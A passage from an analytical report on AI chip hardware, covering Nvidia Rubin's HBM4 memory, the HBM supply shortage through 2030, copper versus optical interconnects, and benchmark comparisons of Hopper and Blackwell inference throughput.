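Rubin still has eight stacks, but they use a new generation of memory called HBM4. According to Nvidia, HBM4's interface is twice as wide, with 2,048 data wires per stack instead of 1,024. Each wire also runs about 1.2 times as fast as Blackwell's, so memory bandwidth rises another 2.4-fold. Nvidia first announced Rubin with 13 TB per second. SemiAnalysis reports that the company then asked memory makers for wire speeds well above the HBM4 standard to catch up with AMD. The finished chip reads 19.2 TB per second, short of Nvidia's later target of 22 but far above the original plan.

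Taller memory stacks add capacity. The B300 has twelve layers per stack, up from eight in the B200, which raised capacity from 192 GB to 288 GB. Bandwidth did not change because the number and speed of the wires stayed the same.

Stacking more layers is closer to its limit than the other methods. A stack has to be level with the processor beside it, and twelve layers nearly fill the 720 micrometres that the industry standard used to allow. The standards body has raised the limit to 775 micrometres, the thickness of an ordinary silicon wafer, which makes room for sixteen layers. To reach twenty, manufacturers would have to make the layers thinner and shrink the gaps between them, or join the layers without the tiny metal bumps that now connect them. Patel and colleagues note that memory makers keep postponing this last method, called hybrid bonding, and think that stacks may stop at sixteen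 layers.

Adding layers also makes a memory stack more likely to be defective. If 99% of the bonds between layers succeed, about 92% of eight-layer stacks work, compared with about 85% of sixteen-layer stacks.

Adding memory stacks requires more room along the processor's edge. Nvidia made that room by putting two compute dies in each Blackwell package, and it plans to put four in Rubin Ultra. But a package with two dies also uses about twice as much silicon. The H100 has five stacks for its single die, while Blackwell has four per die, so part of the apparent improvement in memory comes from making the package bigger.

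Rubin has no more HBM than the B300, but Nvidia enlarged the slower memory attached to the CPUs in the same rack. Each CPU in a Rubin rack has up to 1.5 TB, compared with 480 GB in the Blackwell generation. Nvidia lists up to 54 TB of this memory for the whole rack, alongside 20.7 TB of HBM. Operators can store the KV caches of paused conversations there and move them back to HBM when the user or agent resumes. Active requests still need HBM, because the link from each CPU to its two GPUs has only about a twentieth of the bandwidth of the GPUs' own memory.

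All scale-up links inside the rack are still copper. Ian Buck of Nvidia told reporters in March 2026 that a rack has more than 5,000 copper cables. Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026) reports that the company moved to liquid cooling partly to fit as many chips as possible within the cables' reach. Rubin's links are 1.7 times as fast as Blackwell's, and its switches can add up partial results in transit, so the chips don't have to exchange all of them. Nvidia estimates that this speeds up tensor parallelism by as much as 20%.

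Domains much larger than one rack need optical links. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe a planned system that joins eight racks of 72 Rubin Ultra packages each, with copper links inside each rack and optical links between racks. (Nvidia calls it NVL576, the name it had earlier given to the 144-package rack.) They expect Nvidia to build this system only in test volumes and to begin volume production with a 1,152-package system in the following generation, Feynman, which Peddie (2026) dates to 2028.

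Nvidia already produces switches with co-packaged optics, which put the converter between electrical and optical signals beside the switch chip instead of in a separate plug-in module. Nvidia says these switches make a network five times as power-efficient. But they serve the scale-out network, and the step that would enlarge the scale-up domain is still to come.

The gain from that step is also unclear. Nvidia has a working prototype with 576 Blackwell packages, and Buck said of it, "The models today don't benefit from that, but the models tomorrow will." The formula for requests per chip is consistent with his statement. With 288 GB per package, going from 72 packages to 576 raises requests per chip by 6% for a 1.4 TB model and by about 80% for a 10 TB model.

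### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Nvidia has also tried to get more from its memory by dividing inference between different kinds of chip. Prefill uses little memory bandwidth, so running it on an ordinary GPU wastes HBM, the most expensive component of a B300 package. In September 2025 the company announced Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill alone. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) puts its 4-bit arithmetic speed at 60% of Rubin's, but its bandwidth at only a tenth. The CPX's 128 GB of memory is of the type found in graphics cards, which costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM. The chip also has no scale-up links, since pipeline parallelism can run over the slower network. Moving prefill to CPX chips would free Rubin chips to use their bandwidth for decode.

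In January 2026 Zhao and Liu cited CPX as a sign that a trend towards specialised inference chips had begun. Two months later Nvidia shelved it. Buck still thought it was a good idea, but said that existing GPUs handle prefill well enough and that operators can speed up prefill by adding more GPUs. CPX has therefore contributed nothing to the growth of AI compute so far, although Patel and colleagues had ranked its announcement second only to the 72-chip rack's.

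Nvidia gave priority to a decode chip from Groq, a startup whose technology it had licensed for $20 billion. The chip keeps its data in SRAM, memory built into the processor, which Buck said is seven times as fast as HBM. SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so each chip holds only 500 MB, less than 1/500 as much as a Rubin package.

Neither chip handles all of decode well, so they split the work on every token. The GPUs run attention, the step in which a model compares the new token with all the earlier ones. Attention reads each request's own KV cache, which needs a lot of memory. The Groq chips run the experts, which use the same parameters for every request. Intermediate results travel between the GPUs and the Groq chips in each layer, and the software alternates between batches so that neither has to wait. The GPUs no longer need to store the experts, which leaves more HBM for caches and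 allows larger batches.

Buck said that two Groq racks and one Rubin rack can run a very large model at 1,000 tokens a second, and that reaching this speed with Groq chips alone would take dozens of racks. But a Groq rack's 256 chips have only 128 GB of SRAM in total, so two racks can hold about a quarter of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. The rest presumably stays in slower memory.

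Groq's chips add to the total supply. Patel and colleagues point out that the chips need no HBM and are made on a Samsung process that is not short of capacity, unlike the TSMC process that other leading AI chips depend on. But the chips' main benefit is speed for users who will pay for it. Buck said that Rubin racks alone can serve the volume market of chatbots, research tools and offline work.

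### More chips or better chips

Total bandwidth can grow through more chips or more bandwidth per chip, but only growth per chip is evidence of a trend in memory technology. The bandwidth of Nvidia's best package rose from 3.35 TB per second in 2022 to 8 TB per second in 2025, or about 1.34-fold a year. Total bandwidth grew 4.1-fold a year, so the number of chips must have roughly tripled annually. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for only about a fifth of the growth. This split is approximate because Nvidia's newest package is not the average chip, but recent figures for Google's TPUs also show units growing faster than performance per chip. According to Epoch AI, shipments through Google's partner Broadcom rose by about 65% in units and doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, so computing power per chip rose only 1.2-fold.

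Tripling the number of chips does increase capacity. But it depends on budgets and factories, and it would have tripled total bandwidth even if no chip had improved since 2022.

Including Rubin raises the growth rate per chip to about 1.55-fold a year, since bandwidth per package grew 5.7-fold in the four years from the H100 to Rubin. The lower figure of 1.34 comes from stopping the measurement in 2025, at the end of a flat stretch. Blackwell had already reached 8 TB per second in 2024, so Nvidia's bandwidth rose 2.4-fold from 2022 to 2024 and 2.4-fold again from 2024 to 2026. These equal increases, achieved by different means, are the best evidence that bandwidth per chip follows a trend, but there are only two of them. The rate also falls to 1.3-fold a year if bandwidth is measured per compute die instead of per package.

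A rate of 1.55 is also close to the 1.6-fold yearly growth in the arithmetic speed of AI chips, so memory has kept up with arithmetic without clearly pulling ahead. A more exact comparison uses the batch size, which is the number of requests a chip must process together to stay busy. Counting only parameters, an H100 needs 295 requests with 16-bit numbers and Rubin needs 208, so the balance has improved. But the balance has worsened for 4-bit arithmetic, where Nvidia has put much of its recent effort. The original Blackwell chip needs about 310 requests and Rubin about 460, because Nvidia raised 4-bit speed 3.5-fold and memory bandwidth only 2.4-fold.

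Rubin has barely begun to affect the installed base. Tom's Hardware estimated from prices that Nvidia would ship between 183,500 and 286,100 Rubin GPUs in the quarter to October 2026. These would add 3.5–5.5 million TB per second of memory bandwidth, or 5–8% of the total that vendors shipped from 2022 to 2025. That is a lot for a new product in a single quarter, and Rubin's share of sales is still rising.

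Rubin's gain in inference capacity looks much smaller than Blackwell's. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Blackwell's GB300 has eight times the inference capacity of an H200 on Epoch AI's index, and Rubin has about 2.2 times that of a GB300. Memory bandwidth rose 1.67-fold from the H200 to the GB300, by the cloud provider FPT's figures, and 2.4-fold from the GB300 to Rubin. Rubin's gain in inference capacity is thus about what one would expect from its faster memory, while Blackwell's was nearly five times its gain in bandwidth. Memory became faster again with Rubin, but whatever else contributed to Blackwell's large gain did not recur.

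These are calculated capacities, and when Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, the GB300 reached only about half of the predicted output. Nvidia's tenfold claim for Rubin is hard to compare with them because, on its product page, the company claims up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the older GB200, for one particular model.

Epoch AI itself expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, while the capacity of the installed base grew 4.6-fold. Unless sales growth speeds up again, the installed base's growth will fall towards 3.3-fold a year.

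## The view that memory supply will hold compute growth back

Memory makers ended 2026 with more orders for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than they could fill, and most AI chips cannot ship without it. Some engineers and market analysts therefore expect memory to slow the growth of AI compute. They also make an older argument, that memory and interconnect improve more slowly than arithmetic speed.

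### Arithmetic and bandwidth since the 1990s

Engineers call this argument the memory wall, a term that William Wulf and Sally McKee coined in 1995. They argued that processors and memory were both getting exponentially faster, but processors were improving at a higher rate, so the gap between them would also grow exponentially. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami, Yao and colleagues measured the gap in server hardware over twenty years. Peak arithmetic speed grew threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, arithmetic speed grew 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold.

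Part of this gap comes from how it is measured. Gholami and colleagues attribute a more than tenfold gain in arithmetic speed to the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, but that switch also halves the bytes to read for each number. The gap is narrower when the number format is held constant. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covers 47 AI chips, found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every four. Operations per byte therefore rose by about 14% a year, compared with 37% in the older data.

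The choice of number format can even reverse the trend. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The two Google researchers expect the gap to keep growing. In 64-bit arithmetic it has since shrunk, because Nvidia stopped improving 64-bit speed. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), a paper on scientific computing, reports that the ratio of 64-bit arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth fell from 10.1 operations per byte on the H100 to 1.5 on Rubin. Language models don't use 64-bit numbers, so neither result is strong evidence about AI.

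The table uses formats that language models use. It shows how many requests a chip must process together to stay busy, counting only parameters, and how many 16-bit operations it can do for each byte its scale-up links carry. The table gives a range for the B200 because Nvidia rates it higher in racks than in eight-chip servers.

| Chip | Year | Requests, 16-bit | Requests, smallest floating-point format | 16-bit operations per byte of link bandwidth |
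|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 153 | 153 (16-bit) | 520 |
| H100 | 2022 | 295 | 295 (8-bit) | 1,100 |
| B200 | 2024 | 280–310 | 280–310 (4-bit) | 1,250–1,390 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 208 | 460 (4-bit) | 1,330 |

Patel and Singh conclude that arithmetic is outrunning bandwidth, since 16-bit speed grew about sevenfold from the A100 to the B200 while memory bandwidth grew only fourfold. But nearly all of that divergence happened between the A100 and the H100. In 16-bit work, the gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth has not widened since 2022, and Rubin narrows it. In the smallest format, the number of requests has tripled in six years, or grown about 1.2-fold a year. The argument therefore still applies to models that run in 4-bit numbers, though the gap widens more slowly than it used to.

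Interconnect bandwidth has also grown faster than its historical rate. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* lists 160 GB per second for each Nvidia chip in 2016 and 3,000 GB per second in 2026. That is 1.34-fold growth a year, compared with 1.18-fold in the data from Gholami and colleagues.

The gap looks much worse per watt and per dollar. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit arithmetic per watt grew 55% a year, while memory bandwidth per watt grew only 19%. Bandwidth per dollar grew 5.6% a year, which means it takes almost 13 years to double. Nesov forecasts that compute will grow 1.4-fold a year once budgets level off. If bandwidth per dollar kept growing at its past rate, memory-limited work would grow far more slowly than that. However, the prices include Nvidia's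 profit margin, so the per-dollar figures understate how much the technology improved.

### Why taller stacks cost more

HBM is made of DRAM, the same basic type of memory that ordinary computers use, but its price has risen while the price of ordinary DRAM has fallen. Ma and Patterson report that HBM cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. From 2022 to 2025, the cost of DDR4, an ordinary kind of DRAM, fell 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth. All memory prices jumped in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the two kinds to keep diverging in price in the long run.

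They attribute the increase to the difficulty of making taller stacks from denser chips. Some of it may reflect strong demand, since AI chips boomed from 2023 to 2025 while buyers were abandoning DDR4, an old standard.

Memory makers build taller stacks partly because the capacity of individual DRAM dies is growing slowly. It used to quadruple every three to six years. Quadrupling from the 8-gigabit die of 2014 will take more than ten years, so annual growth has fallen from at least 1.26-fold to less than 1.15-fold. The maximum capacity of a stack rose 16-fold between the first HBM in 2013 and HBM4 in 2026. Denser dies contributed a factor of four, and stacking sixteen dies instead of four contributed another factor of four.

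To add a layer, the manufacturer grinds a die very thin, runs vertical connections through it and bonds it to the die below. A bad bond can waste all the good dies in its stack, and taller stacks have more bonds that can fail, so each working gigabyte costs more. Going from eight layers to sixteen raises that cost by about 8% if 99% of bonds succeed and about 28% if 97% do. A new stack is therefore most expensive before the manufacturer has mastered the process. *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), a note from the market research firm TrendForce, describes such early uncertainty about twelve-layer stacks of HBM4E, the version after HBM4.

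HBM also takes up more silicon than ordinary DRAM. Memory makers produce HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same supply of wafers, the silicon discs they cut into dies. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates HBM's share of each, with the wafer shares measured at the end of the year. The last column is calculated by division.

| Year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Wafer area per bit, relative to other DRAM |
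|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*, reports that Samsung expects HBM4E and HBM5 to need larger dies with many more layers of metal wiring. Each additional bit of HBM is therefore likely to displace even more ordinary memory.

### How much of the world's HBM goes to AI

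Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. These companies can therefore expand their use of logic dies quickly by outbidding phone makers, while their use of HBM can grow only about as fast as the HBM market does.

Epoch AI calculated the HBM figure by estimating how many chips the four companies produced, multiplying by memory per chip and an assumed price, and comparing the result with total HBM sales. It had to infer many of the chip numbers from revenue, but even a large error in those numbers would not close the gap between 90% and 12%.

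According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the main bottleneck in AI chip production until early 2025 was advanced packaging, the process that joins compute dies and HBM on a shared base. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the constraint. New US export controls also gave American designers a one-time increase in HBM supply by closing the Chinese market. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before the controls took effect.

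Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of chip designers' spending on components rose from 52% (range 48–56%) in early 2024 to 63% (60–67%) in late 2025. The ranges reflect uncertainty in HBM prices. Total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. But newer chips carry much more memory, so the rising share only partly reflects scarcity.

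Memory makers can produce more HBM by taking wafers from ordinary DRAM. TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow 50–60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. HBM's share of wafers should rise from 22% to 30% that year, which alone would multiply output by 1.36. All other improvements, including new factories and denser dies, would then contribute only a factor of 1.1 to 1.2.

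That reallocation cannot last, because HBM's share of wafers would pass 100% in 2031 if it kept growing 1.36-fold a year. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites an expectation that the share will reach almost 40% by 2029, which implies growth of only about 1.15-fold a year after 2027. If the other sources of growth contributed as much as before, HBM output would then grow about 1.3-fold a year.

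### Memory per unit of compute

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Suppose that this continued through 2027 while HBM shipments grew by TrendForce's 50–60%. The memory available for each unit of compute would change by a factor of

1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.60 to 1.6 ÷ 2.5 = 0.64

which is a fall of 36–40% in one year. After three such years, about a quarter would be left. If chipmakers refused to accept any fall, compute could grow only 1.5- to 1.6-fold a year. If they accepted a fall of 20%, it could grow 1.9- to 2-fold.

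A fall of nearly 40% is easier to achieve than it sounds, because switching from Nvidia's B300 to its Rubin GPU cuts memory per unit of 16-bit compute by 37%. Both chips have 288 GB of memory, but by Nvidia's figures for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, each Rubin does 4 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 2.5 quadrillion on a B300. In 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast, so the cut is about 70%.

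Peak compute could therefore still grow 2.5-fold in 2027 under the HBM forecast. Chipmakers can keep adding arithmetic capacity without adding memory, but in memory-limited work the extra capacity would sit idle, lowering utilisation. To repeat this growth every year, they would also need a comparable jump in arithmetic speed every year.

Inference capacity is more exposed to limits on memory supply. For a given model and cache size, the number of requests that a year's new chips can hold grows no faster than their total memory, which grows 1.5- to 1.6-fold in 2027. Output can grow faster, because Rubin reads each gigabyte 2.4 times as fast as the B300. If shipments moved entirely from B300s to Rubins in one year while total memory grew 1.5-fold, total bandwidth would grow 3.6-fold. But that gain comes from the change to HBM4, and memory makers have usually taken about three years to introduce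 a new generation.

Bandwidth had not fallen behind computing power by the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 grew 4.1-fold a year, faster than their computing power. The supply argument is mainly about later years. TrendForce's *Memory Wall Bottleneck* (2026) estimated that HBM demand grew more than 130% in 2025 and forecast growth of more than 70% in 2026. With the 50–60% forecast for 2027, these figures suggest that demand growth is steadily slowing. The 2026 figure is doubtful, however, because TrendForce's later estimates have HBM's share of all DRAM bits rising only from 8% to 9% that year. Total DRAM output would have to grow by about half for both the forecast and the share estimates to be right.

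### How long the shortage could last

*2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported in August 2026 that manufacturers had already settled much of their allocation for 2027. By late October Samsung had sold all its HBM for 2027 and expected a tight market through 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expected supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

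SK Hynix, a leading supplier of HBM to Nvidia, expects the memory shortage to last until 2030. Reports differ on how much it has already sold. Khaleej Times reports that its DRAM and HBM are sold out through 2029. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, cites the company's earnings presentation for the smaller and safer claim that long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

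Suppliers also have a reason to predict a long shortage. SK Hynix's shares rose 10.9% on the day of its forecast. Samsung's fell the next day, which an analyst attributed partly to its less bullish outlook for the shortage. Signed contracts are better evidence than forecasts, but they show only that demand exceeds supply. Output can grow at a fast rate, such as 50–60% a year, even when every chip is sold in advance.

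The shortage could also end because demand drops. In October, SK Hynix's shares were still down by about half from their mid-2026 peak, as investors worried about delays in building data centres and the returns on AI spending. If demand did drop, memory would stop being scarce, but compute growth would slow anyway, for the budget reasons that Nesov gives.

### Copper and optical links

The scale-up links inside Nvidia's racks are copper, and a copper wire loses more of a signal as the frequency rises. The current concentrates near the surface of the wire, which raises its resistance, and the insulation absorbs more energy. Faster signalling therefore shortens the distance a cable can cover, unless engineers use thicker cables or more power to recover the signal.

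Rubin ran into this limit. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that in September 2026 Nvidia quietly lowered the chip's link speed from 3.6 to 3 TB per second, and the total for a rack from 260 to 216. Hardwareluxx says the likely cause is signal quality. The links reportedly could not run reliably at 56 GHz, so Nvidia reduced the frequency to 47 GHz, which also makes the connectors and cables easier to build. The 16% cut in frequency is close to the 17% cut in bandwidth.

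Chipmakers can also raise bandwidth by adding links instead of speeding up signalling. From 2016 to 2022, Nvidia went from four links per chip to 18, while each link's speed rose only from 40 to 50 GB per second. Blackwell kept 18 links and doubled their speed. Rubin has 36 links, but its total bandwidth is only 1.7 times Blackwell's. More links need more cables and connectors, and they take up space along the edge of the processor that HBM also needs.

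Light travels through optical fibre with very little loss, so optical links could connect many racks into one domain. However, converting between electrical and optical signals is expensive and uses power. Co-packaged optics reduce both because the electrical signal travels only a short distance, but Nvidia is unlikely to use optical scale-up links in large volumes before the Feynman generation. Until then, copper will limit most of Nvidia's domains to a single rack. Google has used optics between racks for years, so the obstacles are cost and engineering effort rather than physical limits.

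Neither copper nor fibre removes the fixed delay in each exchange. Ma and Patterson argue that this delay matters more than bandwidth in decode, where chips exchange frequent small messages. Light crosses 100 metres of fibre in about half a microsecond, while a common exchange inside an H100 server takes 30 microseconds. Most of the delay therefore comes from chips, switches and software, where engineers can still reduce it. They propose layouts with fewer steps between chips, and switches that combine partial results in transit, as Rubin's switches already do.

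A memory shortage increases the load on the network. With less memory per chip, each model has to be spread over more chips, which then have to exchange more data. For example, the parameters of a 10 TB model fit on 35 chips with 288 GB each, but they need 53 chips with 192 GB each.

### Ways around the shortage

Memory makers are spending heavily on new capacity. SK Hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025, and Samsung's chip division raised its spending by 62% to 76.8 trillion won. Epoch AI notes that customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and for the lithography machines inside them.

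New factories will come too late to add memory supply in 2027 and probably in 2028. Samsung told investors that its extra spending in 2027 would add little to output in 2028 because construction and the first production runs take so long. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* mentions a $13 billion SK Hynix plant that will not start until 2030. If HBM supply grew 1.5- to 1.6-fold a year in 2027 and 2028 while compute grew 2.5-fold a year, HBM per unit of compute would fall to 36–41% of its 2026 level.

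Chipmakers can respond sooner by using less memory per chip. The same number of DRAM dies makes 1.5 times as many eight-layer stacks as twelve-layer ones, and a shorter stack can have the same bandwidth. Nvidia is reportedly moving towards eight-layer stacks for Rubin Ultra (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*).

Whether this helps depends on the size of the model. The table compares two ways of using the same amount of DRAM in 72-chip racks. It assumes 19.2 TB per second of bandwidth per chip, a 5 GB cache for each request and memory that is always full.

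| | 10 racks, 288 GB per chip | 15 racks, 192 GB per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, 1.4 TB model | 38,700 | 37,300 |
| Tokens per second, 1.4 TB model | 2.6 million | 3.7 million |
| Requests, 10 TB model | 21,500 | 11,500 |
| Tokens per second, 10 TB model | 1.4 million | 1.1 million |

For the 1.4 TB model, shorter stacks raise output by about 45% and barely reduce the number of requests. For the 10 TB model, they cut output by 20% and nearly halve the number of requests, because every rack must store its own copy of the parameters. The shorter stacks also require 50% more compute dies, packaging and power. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck as Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, so those extra dies may be hard to get.

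*RPU* (2026) takes the idea further with a proposed processor for inference. Each system would use the memory with the most bandwidth per gigabyte that can still hold the model. The designers calculate that this would make a system for Llama 3 405B up to 12.4 times cheaper than the same design with standard HBM3E. The saving comes from not buying capacity that the model cannot use, so it would shrink for larger models or longer texts. The design also depends on memory makers producing a new kind of HBM.

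For models that need the capacity, Ma and Patterson favour high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory found in solid-state drives. They estimate that one stack could hold 512 GB, over ten times as much as a 48 GB stack of HBM4, and read it at the same speed. Flash wears out with repeated writing and takes microseconds to begin each read, so it suits parameters, which don't change during inference, but not the KV cache, which grows with every token. In a rack of 72 chips with 288 GB of HBM each, moving a 10 TB model's parameters to flash would nearly double the space for KV caches, but moving a 1.4 TB model's parameters would add only 7%. High-bandwidth flash is still in development, so it can't ease the present shortage.

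Higher prices can move existing memory to the buyers who value it most, but at first they encouraged suppliers to make ordinary server memory instead of HBM. HBM3E used to cost four to five times as much as server memory, but server memory prices rose so fast that by early 2026 a wafer of it brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM. HBM prices lagged because suppliers set them once a year. TrendForce suggests that customers who want more HBM may have to pay enough to make up the difference in profit, and it expects contract prices for 2027 to rise several-fold.

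AI companies can probably afford higher memory prices. The four American designers spent $52 billion on all their chip components in 2025, while Nvidia alone had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. SK Hynix now keeps about 80% of its revenue as operating profit, so a further price increase would mainly shift profit from chip designers to memory makers.

Other buyers will have to give up some of their memory to AI data centres. In January 2026, TrendForce already expected smartphone production to fall 7% that year, partly because of memory prices. But Engadget reports a projection that AI data centres will take roughly 70% of the world's DRAM in 2026. If that is right, outbidding every other buyer could give data centres a one-time increase in supply of at most a factor of 1.4.

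## How much of the Blackwell gain came from memory and networking

A memory shortage would do the most harm if better memory made recent chips so productive. Blackwell's 72-chip racks generate far more output per chip than the earlier Hopper servers, but estimates of the gain range from about 8 to 100 times. Nvidia changed the memory, the links between chips, the number of chips linked together, the number formats and the software at about the same time, so comparing the oldest system with the newest can't show how much each change contributed.

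### Benchmarks of Hopper and Blackwell

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that repeats its tests as the software for each chip improves. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) reported results for DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, they ran the H100s with the best software techniques available. In 2024, Nvidia promised a 30-fold gain from Blackwell, and the measured maximum was well above that.

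AA-AgentPerf, the agents-per-megawatt benchmark, is closer to the work of coding agents. It uses recorded sessions of up to 200 steps, according to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), and runs them on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. At the slowest of three service levels, three quarters of requests must run at 20 tokens per second or faster. The other two levels require 60 and 180.

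Nvidia says the GB300 runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 at the fastest level. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, a ratio of 24. Per chip, it lists 57.5 agents for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, a ratio of 41. The test somewhat favours the GB300 because Nvidia tuned that system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warned that it might have more room to improve. The power figure also leaves out CPUs, network equipment and cooling.

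*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), released in August 2026, uses 393 recorded sessions in which SemiAnalysis staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its contexts are much longer than those in AA-AgentPerf. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, the median request had 88,000 input tokens, and one in ten had more than 272,000.

| Test | Model | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceX v2 | DeepSeek R1 | GB300 rack in 4-bit, H100 in 8-bit | up to 100× |
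| InferenceX v2 | DeepSeek R1 | GB300 rack and H100, both in 8-bit | up to 65× |
| InferenceX v2 | DeepSeek R1 | GB200 rack and H100, 75 tokens/s per user | up to 55× |
| AA-AgentPerf | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 rack and H200, per megawatt | up to 20× |
| AgentX | Qwen3.5 397B | B300 and H100, per dollar | 12× |
| AgentX | Kimi K3 | GB300 rack and Hopper, per megawatt | 80× |

The 80-fold figure is Nvidia's, as reported in DonanımHaber's *Nvidia Vera Rubin, Blackwell'e fark attı*. Quilici and colleagues note that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large to run well on Hopper, and that neither Nvidia nor the developers of vLLM, a widely used serving program, had done much to optimise the model for Hopper.

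### Why the multiple depends on the required speed

According to SemiWiki's summary of the InferenceX v2 results, Blackwell produces 9.7 to 65 times more tokens per dollar than Hopper, depending on how fast each user must receive them.

Every system trades total output against speed per user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from a test of Nvidia's Rubin racks. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 per user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user.

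The memory formula can show how this trade-off changes the comparison between two chips. If each user must receive *v* tokens a second, a chip with bandwidth *B* has time to read only *B/v* bytes per token. At 60 tokens a second, an H100 can read 56 GB of its 80 GB, so the other 24 GB is no help. The chip must read its share of the parameters first, and what remains is available for the users' KV caches:

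cache per chip = min(M, B/v) − W/N

As before, M is the memory of one chip, W is the size of the parameters, and N is the number of chips that share them. The table uses DeepSeek R1 in 8-bit form, which takes up 671 GB. A server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory, so the model needs two servers.

| Tokens/s per user | Cache per chip, 16 H100s | Cache per chip, GB300 rack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
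| 20 | 38 GB | 279 GB | 7 |
| 40 | 38 GB | 191 GB | 5 |
| 60 | 14 GB | 124 GB | 9 |
| 75 | 2.7 GB | 97 GB | 36 |
| 80 | none | 91 GB | no limit |

The hardware is the same in every row, yet the ratio rises from 5 to 36 and then has no upper limit, because at 80 tokens a second the H100s spend all their time reading parameters. The throughput of real H100s falls more gradually as speed rises, because a mixture-of-experts model with few requests reads only some of its experts, and modern software can generate several tokens per read. But multiples that begin with "up to" usually come from speeds the old system can barely reach. Customers who need those speeds do get that gain, but on slower work one new chip replaces far fewer old ones.

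Smaller hardware changes show the same effect. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* listed 255 tokens a second per chip for the B200 and 247 for the B300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, when each user had to receive 75. At 100 tokens a second per user, the B200 managed only 117 and the B300 193. A requirement one third higher turned a tie into a 64% lead. (The two chips ran different serving software, so memory may not be the whole reason.)

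### More memory on the same chip

Comparing Nvidia's H200 with its H100 nearly isolates the effect of memory, because the two have the same arithmetic speed and links, but the H200 has 1.76 times the memory and 1.43 times the memory bandwidth. CloudRift's *Blackwell Dominates. Benchmarking LLM Inference on NVIDIA B200, H200, H100* compares eight of each on GLM-4.6, another large Chinese model. With contexts of 2,000 tokens, the H200s produced 10,449 tokens a second and the H100s 7,816, a ratio of 1.34. With contexts of 16,000 tokens, the figures were 5,588 and 2,834, a ratio of 1.97.

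That is about what the memory formula predicts. GLM-4.6 has roughly 355 billion parameters, which in 8-bit form fill more than half of the H100 server's memory. The H200 server has 2.7 times as much room left for caches and takes 1.23 times as long to read its whole memory, so it should produce about 2.2 times as much output when memory is the limit.

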